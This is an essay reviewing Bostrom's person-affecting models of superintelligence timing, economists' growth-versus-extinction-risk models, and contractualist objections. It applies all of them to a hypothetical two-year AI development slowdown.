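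But these results rest on a simplification that makes delay look worse than it is. The model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is now less than 0.8%, since the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year among eight billion people. The rate is this low because most deaths occur in old age and most people alive today are young. The model's rate is a fair guide over several decades, but over two years it overstates deaths about threefold.

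With the present death rate in the formula, waiting two years gives 1,174 expected years instead of 1,134, and the break-even falls from four points to 1.1. The agreement then needs only a 22% chance of holding. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay is clearly years, not months. After this correction, the person-affecting view still gives a case against decades of delay, but little reason to oppose a two-year slowdown.

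### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people want from their remaining years, for example by discounting welfare in later years. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years that people have without AI are worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, so the risk of losing everything soon matters more. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%.

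Assuming that life after a successful launch is better as well as longer favours an earlier launch date. The effect is stronger with discounting, because impatient people dislike waiting for a better life.

The last change accounts for people's caution. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately, so he raises the number of years (discounted and adjusted for quality) to the power of 0.74, an exponent based on studies in health economics. Thirty-five times as many years then count for only about 14 times as much.

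The table below applies his formulas to the test case. The second column gives the best delay for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Break-even, 2.5% death rate | Break-even, present death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 4.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 2.8 points | below zero |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | none | 6.1 points | 3.1 points |
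| 3% discount, life ten times as good | none | 8.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, caution | 1 year | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |

A five-point fall in risk is enough to justify a delay on most of these assumptions. It is not enough when people care more about the near future and expect life after the launch to be much better, which at the present death rate means several times as good. The "below zero" in the second row means that a delay is worthwhile even if research achieves nothing, because people who care more about the near future would rather live two more years before taking a gamble that could kill them.

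Discounting explains most of the result in the rows that go against the test case. If people do not discount, doubling the quality of later life leaves the break-even at four points, and it would never rise above 4.1, however good or long that life might be. This is because a better or longer later life raises the loss to those who die waiting and the loss to everyone in a catastrophe in the same proportion. For the same reason, the 1,400-year figure, which some readers found arbitrary, hardly affects the result. Using a million years instead would shorten the best delay in the first row from eight months to five.

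This weakens the argument against the test case's slowdown for the many utilitarians who reject discounting welfare. Someone who counts only people now alive, weighs their years equally and accepts the test case's numbers should support the slowdown if it is likely to hold. Bostrom includes discounting because many people discount their own futures, which is a relevant reason in a study of their interests. A utilitarian may still think that these people will later regret having discounted their futures.

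### Why the old, sick and poor should prefer speed

A slowdown can be good on average for people now alive, or good for a healthy young adult, and still be very bad for someone who is old or seriously ill. In the test case, someone who survives the two years has an 85% chance of a long life instead of an 80% chance. The wait is worthwhile only if their chance of dying during it is below about 6%. Most young adults' risk is far below that. In rich countries, people usually pass that level in their seventies, and someone with advanced cancer may pass it at any age.

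Poverty strengthens the case for launching superintelligence earlier because it lowers the quality of people's lives as well as shortening them. People who live comfortably have a lot to lose in a catastrophe, and a successful launch might make their lives only somewhat better. It could make life many times better for someone who is hungry or in constant pain. Bostrom therefore argues that the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally want superintelligence earlier than people who are comfortable and secure.

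If the people with most to gain from speed are also worse off, prioritarianism shortens the delay, because it gives their gains more weight. Suppose a group has one very old man with a 20% chance of dying within two years and four younger people with a 1% chance each. In the test case, he loses about 166 expected years by waiting, while the others gain about 60 each, or 240 in all. A utilitarian would wait. But if a year for the old man counts one and a half times as much because he is worse off, his loss comes to 249 and the group should launch.

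Bostrom argues that people in poor countries cannot wait longer than people in rich ones, even though they are younger, because they still have fewer years left to live on average. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and the difference in age offsets only part of that gap.

The argument also needs a rule for deciding whether an old person is worse off than a young one. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom thinks the years already lived should not count against anyone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that kills at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just for having lived less so far. Both would die at the same age without the drug, so perhaps their claims are equal. If people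 instead count as badly off when their total lifespan will be short, the argument still supports a somewhat shorter delay for rich countries, because young people there can expect to live longer in total than people who are now old, thanks to decades of medical progress. Bostrom leaves the answer open for poor countries, where many infants die.

However, prioritarians can also apply their weighting to how people's lives actually turn out. Under the square-root rule from the first section, with years lived as a rough measure of welfare, a five-year-old who dies instead of living another 1,400 years loses about 35 units, and a 75-year-old loses about 30. The child's death counts for more because she has lived so few years. A catastrophe would kill people of all ages, while those who die during a delay are mostly old, so this version slightly favours waiting. Whether prioritarianism shortens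 the delay therefore depends on whether it gives extra weight to those who would be badly off without AI or to those who end up with the least.

### Whether seventy years are enough

Many people would also say that dying at nine is worse than dying at 90. Bostrom calls a strong version of this the "full cup" view, in which a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, and further years add little.

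On this view the best delay becomes significantly longer. Most of the 1,400 years that AI might add would be worth little, although a better quality of life would still count. The young would have the most at stake, since a launch could kill them before they have had their seventy years. The old would lose little by dying, either while they wait or in a catastrophe, so their interests would hardly affect the choice. A prioritarian would now give extra weight to the young.

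Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with what usually accompanies it. Old people today often suffer from several illnesses at once, lose friends and independence, and worry about being a burden, so more years like that may understandably seem to have limited appeal. The years that superintelligence might provide would come with restored health, and friends and family could expect to live on as well. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on their behalf had expected them to give up more.

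The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but weaker evidence of how much people would value a 900th year. A person can believe that life is still valuable after seventy and also think that a child's first seventy years matter more than an adult's next seven hundred. The exponent of 0.74 only partly captures this view, because it applies to the years people have left and ignores the years they have already had. Even with that exponent, centuries of extra life can compensate for a sizeable chance of early death.

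### The replies to the paper

The paper surprised people who knew Bostrom as a leading voice on extinction risk, among them the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. But it was less of a change than it seemed, since *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's guide to his 2014 book, already includes the argument that a person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

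Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". If anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that they follow from a premise he merely wanted to explore. Häggström thinks a researcher is also responsible for which premises he explores first, especially when the companion study on future generations may come too late. In an online discussion, Bostrom told other critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own overall view. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth and is therefore worth working out separately, as his earlier papers did for the opposite view, and this is normal practice in philosophy. The readers who remained unhappy complained mainly about tone, noting that the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only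 if future generations do not count.

A sharper objection is about who survives. Suppose superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. If nobody knows who will be spared, everyone has 42 expected years, the same as if there were a 97% chance that everybody dies and a 3% chance that everybody gets 1,400 years. In the launch-or-never model, both are better than never launching, which gives 40 years. One reader thought that almost everybody would find the certain death of 97% of people monstrous, and that the gamble with everybody's life is worse because it will probably leave nobody to have children. The later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best plan is to wait about nine years and then launch at a risk of 32%.

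Bostrom answered that the two deals differ in ways his sum leaves out. A lottery that kills some and spares others produces great inequality, which people may object to even if everyone had the same chance. There may also be a moral difference between killing people and letting a technology develop. Both answers are reasonable, but they do little to defend his model, because a strict utilitarian considers equal totals equally good.

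Other readers objected that the model measures people's welfare and leaves out much of what they want. Parents want their children to have good lives, and many people would hate the world to end even if they were going to die first. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but the grandchildren may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. He conceded that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

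That wish could matter a great deal, because people would lose little life expectancy by waiting somewhat longer than is best for them. One reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, such people could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of nearly 19%. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. So even people who give future generations far less weight than the total view does could favor a much longer delay.

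Häggström makes a related objection about consent. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would not name even 1% and would find the question bizarre. Bostrom could say that they misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent. The surgery analogy is also weakest here, since no surgeon operates on eight billion people because the operation would be good for them on average. Replying to a similar point, Bostrom said that an analysis of the odds is useful whoever ought to decide about AI, just as it is useful to patients, who make the final decision about surgery. A consent rule would not automatically favour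 delay either, because those who would die during a slowdown have not agreed to it.

Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a far longer wait. If people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, they could postpone superintelligence for 50 years and face less risk of dying in that time than they would in ten years at today's mortality rates. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main results assume there won't be one. In the discussion he said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

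Some critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried more about how people would use the paper than about its models. They expected people to cite it to argue that AI should go faster in general, then retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom thought this was plausible, adding that it happens to much of his work and that he has no particular talent for staying on message. The paper's slogan, "Swift to harbor, slow to berth", is more cautious than a general case for speed. It recommends fast progress until superintelligence is within reach and then a readiness to pause before launching it, because the later models assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study.

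## How economists trade growth against the risk of extinction

Bostrom's life-year model is mostly about how long people live. Several economists have asked a similar question about living standards, namely how much extinction risk would be worth taking for much faster growth. They usually answer it for a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everyone, wants the highest total welfare and has no rivals. The planner is in effect a utilitarian for whom coordination takes no resources and always works.

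To compare growth with survival, the planner needs to know how much consumption (what people spend on goods and services) a year of life is worth. Economists infer this from how people treat small risks. If workers typically want an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 such workers receive $10 million between them for one expected death. American government agencies use roughly that figure when they assess safety rules. A 40-year-old has about 40 years left, which makes each year worth around $250,000. Charles Jones of Stanford, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), puts average American consumption at $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The ratio is well above one because the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter, matter far more than the last few thousand.

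### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. The planner chooses the number of years, T. If humanity survives, people keep the higher level of consumption forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

**e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))**

where c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is the welfare of someone who consumes c in a year, with death counted as zero. One more year of AI brings a δ chance of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar adds u′(c) to welfare. Dividing the loss and the gain by c × u′(c) expresses both in years of consumption, and the planner keeps using AI as long as

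**δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c))**

Here v is the value of a year of life, which is 6 today. If AI brings 10% growth, the planner should start using it only if the yearly risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

In Jones's first model, the size of the population and the discount rate cancel out, because everyone who will ever live shares in both the growth and the risk. Counting future generations therefore doesn't make the planner more cautious, although it made Bostrom's utilitarian willing to wait for millions of years. The results differ because delay in *Astronomical Waste* only postpones what civilisation achieves, while the growth that people forgo in Jones's model is lost forever.

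As people get richer, v rises, since they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on a number that economists call γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone twice as rich. Jones's results for 10% growth are:

| γ | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
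|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | none |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | none |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | none |

At a yearly risk of 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 10. With log utility, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption (in multiples of today's), so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is 67%. With γ at 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner switches AI off immediately for every value of γ, because v starts at 6 and 2% times 6 is 12%, more than the 10% growth rate.

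Jones says the two risk rates are "completely made up" and uses them to show what the answer depends on. With log utility, it is optimal to run AI for 40 years if the risk is 1%, but not at all if it is 2%.

### Why infinite wealth may be worth little

When γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, no matter how much people consume. With γ at 2 and Jones's value of life, welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Welfare is therefore 6 today. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and doubling again raises it to 6.75, but it can never reach 7. However rich AI made people, it would improve a year of life by less than a sixth.

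To see what this means for risk, Jones uses a second model in which AI brings a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept rather than do without AI forever.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespans double | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lifespans double |
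|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. With γ at exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing, and many economists use values of γ above 1.

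Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. Both extinction and medicine can be measured in years of life, and an extra year does not lose its value as people get richer. Doubling lifespans raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. The effect is even larger if the planner hardly discounts the future. The acceptable risk then falls towards zero if lifespans stay the same, because there is more future to lose, but Jones finds that it can exceed 90% if AI doubles lifespans, since every later generation would also live longer.

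The 90% figure, like Bostrom's 97%, comes from a choice between AI now and no AI ever, which is why it seems to contradict the total view's preference for safety. A two-year slowdown would deny longer lives only to people who die before the medicine arrives, and later generations would still benefit from it.

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, lets AI raise population growth as well. If AI doubles that growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk in one version of the model rises from 30% to 52%. If each additional person counts for less than the one before, the acceptable risk drops to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly the weight falls. But a total utilitarian can't use those lower figures, because on that view every additional happy person counts equally.

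### The test case

By Jones's first rule, cutting the risk by five percentage points is worth 5% × 6, or 30% of consumption. Two years without AI's 10% growth would cost about 20% of consumption, so the slowdown does more good than harm. To break even, it would have to cut the risk by 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3 percentage points, which means the agreement would need a two-in-three chance of holding.

This first-order approximation treats the changes as small and counts the lost growth in full, even though without the slowdown people would have only an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy it. Solving the first model exactly gives a break-even of 2.7 points with log utility and 2.4 with γ = 2.

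Even these figures probably overstate the loss from delay. Ordinary growth would continue during the two years, and people would live through those years before facing the risk of extinction. A two-year delay in wealth also matters less and less as everyone gets richer. Jones's second model can account for all this if the planner can launch later. He mentions that waiting for a lower risk may be best but leaves this option out of his calculations. The last column of the next table assumes that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, as in one of Bostrom's examples.

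| Assumptions | Break-even for the test case | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, same lifespans | 0.7 points | 12 years |
| γ = 1, lifespans double | 1.6 points | 7.5 years |
| γ = 2, same lifespans | below zero | 30 years |
| γ = 2, lifespans double | 0.5 points | 13 years |

The test case passes easily in every row. In the third row, the planner would prefer to wait even if safety research achieved nothing, because a 20% risk is far above the 4.9% this planner would accept. Launching after two years at a 15% risk would still be a mistake on those assumptions, and the planner would agree to the slowdown only because it is better than launching now.

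Safety progress is worth less if people can switch AI off, as they can in the first model. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% lowers the total risk by about 2.7 percentage points if people would otherwise use AI for 40 years, but by less than half a point if they would stop after four and a half years.

### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion. The phrase p(doom) is slang for the probability that AI ends in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They split it into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which began well later go wrong and nobody can correct them (p₄). Then

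**p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]**

If each probability is one half, the total is 19%, close to the test case's 20%. The last probability matters for a slowdown because more testing before launch may not reveal a fault that appears decades later.

In the main example, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With log utility, the acceptable risk rises to 45%.

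Caution about risk explains only part of the 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or over $17 million at Jones's consumption figure, which is hard to reconcile with the risks people take for money. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and the rest of the example stayed the same, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. The two papers' results therefore differ more because of how they value life than because of what they assume about AI.

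At a 3% discount rate, the same planner would also accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it did so at least 196 years after taking over, because welfare that far ahead hardly counts. Utilitarians who reject discounting would find this absurd.

Their finding about how much to sacrifice for safety is more robust. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%. This is more feasible than it sounds, because if consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up 87.5% of it leaves people only about seven years behind where they would have been. A seven-year delay would be a smaller sacrifice, since people could keep today's living standards while they waited.

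### Paying for safety with money instead of time

A planner might also reduce the risk by paying for more safety research while AI development continues. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's national income (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

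How much of that to spend depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and no amount of money can reduce it below 0.5%. Spending a whole year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. If only people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Also counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

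Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The averages are hard to interpret, since Jones chose the ranges himself and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk. But they show that a strong case for spending doesn't require enormous numbers of future people. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about catastrophes in general. They argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the interests of the far future, since doing so would justify extreme sacrifices today, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments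 do.

In the test case, the planner would have less reason to slow down if money could buy the same five-point fall in risk. Jones's later paper is also slightly less favourable to delay than his first. It puts average consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption and raises the first-order break-even from 3.3 to 4.4 points.

### Learning how dangerous the technology is

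Jones's planner knows the odds from the start, while the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) has to learn them. They model how quickly different industries should adopt a new technology that might do serious damage, some of it irreversible. The best policy is to start slowly and usually to speed up later, because each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe, and a mistake does less lasting harm if few industries have adopted it.

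They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In Jones's rule, faster growth always favours more use because the risk δ stays the same. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether the abilities that make AI useful also make it dangerous.

Gans (2024) replies, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they discover harms only by watching people use AI, slow adoption postpones the discovery, so it can be better to adopt quickly and respond to problems as they appear. The argument is stronger if people can stop using AI when something goes wrong. It works well for faults like biased hiring software, but not for extinction, which nobody could learn from and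 then reverse. Both papers are also mainly about adoption, which governments could restrict in places like hospitals or banks without slowing frontier development.

### What a single planner leaves out

No such planner exists, and the people who decide may be unlike one. Growiec and Prettner suspect that political leaders and the heads of AI companies are unusually willing to take risks, or feel that competition forces them to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a planner with rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence. The planner counts every side's losses from a catastrophe and can wait without fear of coming second. The rivals launch too early, and those most worried that the other side's safeguards are poor have the strongest reason to hurry.

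Competition between investors can have a similar result. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), each investor treats the total risk from AI firms as fixed, because one firm's decision barely changes it. A planner would take that risk into account. Under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity therefore raises human welfare above what a competitive market achieves. This supports coordination in principle, but a result about small cuts cannot justify a two-year delay.

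Poorer people would also accept more extinction risk in exchange for growth than richer people would. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice as much. If AI brings 10% growth, the poorer person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, and the richer one less than 0.8%. In the exact version of Jones's first model, the test case's slowdown breaks even at 5.8 points for the poorer person and 1.1 for the richer one, so the poorer person would narrowly oppose it. Since most people in the world consume less than half the American average, using an American value of life for everyone makes the planner too cautious, at least in this model.

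The gap is much smaller in the second model. If lifespans double, the poorer person breaks even at 0.9 points and the average American at 0.5. The gap shrinks because fast growth would soon make both of them rich, after which a two-year wait would matter little.

But poor people have reason to accept more risk only if AI makes them richer too. In these models, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but the owners of AI companies might receive most of the gains while everyone shares the risk. If consumption grew only half as fast for the poorer person as for the average American, the break-even in the first model would fall from 5.8 to 3.0 points, and the slowdown would be in that person's interest after all.

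Jones also acknowledges that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk than his tables suggest.

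## Objections to deciding by adding up welfare

Bostrom, Ord and Jones disagree about whose welfare to count and how to value it, but they all decide by adding it up. Many moral philosophers think that total welfare isn't enough to determine what people may do to one another. They could accept every number in the test case and still conclude, for reasons other than total welfare, that the slowdown is wrong or that it is a duty.

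### Nobody experiences the total

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, objected in 1971 that utilitarians neglect the separateness of persons. It makes sense for one person to accept a painful operation to gain many healthy years, because the same person has the pain and the years. Utilitarians reason about a whole society in the same way, but when one person suffers so that others can gain, the gains don't compensate the one who suffers.

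Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but every passenger will be late. It seems wrong to let the train kill him, however many passengers it carries. Yet if it carries enough of them, their lost time together outweighs his life, and a utilitarian should let it run. Critics of aggregation object that no passenger suffers more than a short delay, and that nobody suffers the combined delay.

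This objection changes which losses from slowing AI count. In Jones's first model, the loss from waiting is forgone income. For someone who already lives comfortably, a somewhat lower income is a minor inconvenience, and on this view no number of such losses can outweigh a death. Families who cannot afford food still count, and so do patients who die during the wait, because each of those patients loses as much as anyone could. The objection also removes the total view's main argument, that a catastrophe would be enormously bad because of the total loss to Bostrom's 10²³ people, since none of them could lose more than one life.

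Utilitarians reply that nobody has to experience the total for it to matter. Each death is bad for the person who dies, so two deaths are worse than one. Societies also routinely accept deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 20 kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but hardly anyone wants one. The comparison with the railway case is imperfect, because drivers share both the risk and the convenience, whereas the man on the track gains nothing from a punctual train. But AI is more like the roads in this respect, at least if its benefits reach most of the people it endangers.

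### One person's complaint against another's

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed contractualism as an alternative to adding up welfare. It holds that people may act only on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so a million people cannot pool their complaints. Curran explains that such theories compare complaints in pairs and usually choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

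Suppose a woman has cancer that will kill her within two years, and AI launched today would cure her in time if the launch went well. In the test case, the slowdown takes away her 80% chance of survival and raises a healthy 20-year-old's chance by five percentage points. Her complaint is 16 times as strong as his, so under strict contractualism it prevails, even if she is the only such patient in the world and eight billion people are in his position. The case against a slowdown can therefore be stronger under strict contractualism than in Bostrom's models. Her complaint is weaker than his only if her chance of a timely cure after a successful launch is below about 6%.

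However, Scanlon's test is about principles, and people can reject a principle for reasons other than the size of a loss. The patient needs a principle that lets developers risk everyone's life without asking, as long as this might produce cures. The 20-year-old can answer that she wants others to save her, whereas he only wants them not to kill him. Many critics of utilitarianism consider the duty not to kill much stricter than the duty to save. But his answer does not support the test case's slowdown in particular, because developers would still launch two years later at a 15% risk, which he could also reject. A right not to face a large risk of death for other people's benefit would support a halt until the risk is very small, or a ban.

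### When complaints may add up

Few philosophers would let one patient outweigh eight billion people who each face an extra 5% risk of death. Partial aggregation, which Curran credits to Alex Voorhoeve, is a compromise. A prioritarian weights everyone's welfare and then adds it up, but Voorhoeve adds up complaints only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest complaint on the other side. Ten people who face quadriplegia may together outweigh one who faces death, but people who face headaches may not, however many there are.

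Curran draws a test of relevance from his account. A loss is relevant to a stranger's death only if you may refuse to bear it to save the stranger. You may refuse to become quadriplegic but not to have a headache, so a headache is not relevant. She then applies the test to risk. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility, and nobody else can help. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people would say he must cross, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a likely death.

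Now suppose crossing would kill Harry one time in twenty. People would admire him for going, but most would probably not blame him for staying. If so, a five-point risk of death is large enough to count, and the complaints of everyone the slowdown protects add up. Five per cent of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. On the other side, about 124 million people die in two years, and even perfect medicine could be expected to save only about 99 million of them, because a launch today would fail one time in five.

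Partial aggregation therefore favours the slowdown if the agreement has at least a 25% chance of holding and each person's expected reduction in risk, which is smaller because the agreement might fail, is still large enough to count. The threshold in Bostrom's model was 22% with the same death rate, so giving up the full sum changes little when lives are at stake on both sides.

Utilitarians object that the line is arbitrary. Quadriplegia is close enough to death to be weighed against it, losing a leg is close enough to quadriplegia, and similar small steps lead down to a headache. Somebody has to say where the series stops, and the verdict on the slowdown depends on the answer. Anyone who thinks Harry must cross even at a 5% risk of death should side with the patients.

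### Chances beforehand or losers afterwards

Contractualists also disagree about how to measure a complaint when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a million children are about to catch a disease that will paralyse them. A vaccine would protect them but kill one child, and nobody can tell which. Some contractualists judge the vaccine ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand. Each child exchanges certain paralysis for a one-in-a-million risk of death, and hardly any parent would object. Others judge it ex post, by who loses in the end. The child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child who would be paralysed, so a strict ex post view forbids the vaccine even though it improves every child's prospects.

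Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed the ex ante view, which avoids that result. But on this view, if a blood test revealed which child would die, that child could veto the vaccine, even though the number of deaths would be the same. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging ex post. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks the ex ante view captures many intuitions about whether to save the greatest number or those at greatest risk, but cannot be a complete ethics of risk.

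Curran asks what both views imply about catastrophes. A philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. The research would reduce the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million, saving 50 lives in expectation. On the ex ante view, the patients have much stronger claims, because each has nearly a whole life at stake while each of the others gains a one-in-two-million chance of being saved.

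Curran argues that judging ex post does not reverse the verdict, even though the 50 might seem to be real people with complaints as strong as the patients'. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody, so the research would not save 50 people in any outcome. Arthur cannot tell the patients that he let them die to save others, because he is almost certain that he saved no one. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* concludes more broadly that contractualism is largely incompatible with giving priority to the far future.

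Her verdict on Arthur depends on how little his money can do. The slowdown in the test case reduces risk by 100,000 times as much, which is probably enough to pass her test of relevance. But another of her arguments still applies. In 95 out of 100 worlds, the slowdown makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, so a government still could not tell dying patients that it expected to save anyone by making them wait. A utilitarian can answer that shipowners should provide lifeboats even though they save nobody on almost every voyage.

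The patients' outcomes are uncertain too, and it matters whether their chances are linked. The table shows the strongest single complaint against the test case's slowdown, in percentage points of survival. The strongest complaint in favour of the slowdown is always five points, so a strict contractualist opposes it when the figure in the table is above five.

| Dying patients' chance of a timely cure if the launch goes well | Judged beforehand | Judged by who loses |
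|---|---|---|
| 50%, separately for each patient | 40 points | 80 points |
| 2%, separately for each patient | 1.6 points | 80 points |
| 2%, the same breakthrough for all | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

In the second row, no patient has much reason to expect a cure. But with millions of patients, a successful launch would almost certainly save some of them, and on the ex post view those people have a very strong complaint. Two contractualists can therefore reach opposite verdicts even if they agree on every probability.

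*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third way, which discounts complaints by the objective chance of harm instead of by what people know. This is hard to apply to AI, because much of the 20% may reflect ignorance of how AI systems work. The objective risk may be close to 100% if a model already has the faults that would make it kill people, and close to zero otherwise, so the approach gives little guidance to someone who must choose without knowing whether it has them.

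### Whether withholding a cure is a harm

A slowdown imposed by law could stop willing developers from producing cures for willing patients. People who think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help them will want to know whether the slowdown harms these patients or only fails to help them. Two readers argued about this in the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The first held that anyone who blocks the development of a cure harms the patient who then dies, even if the person blocking it calls the cure a forgone benefit. The second replied that people sue the factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. On this view, the disease kills the patients, and they have no right to the results of the scientist's work.

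The first reader thought lawsuits were irrelevant and compared a law against faster AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. In this reader's view, such a law uses force, while a scientist who retires only declines to help. The second reader agreed that the gunman harms the patient but thought that forcing a scientist to retire harms only the scientist.

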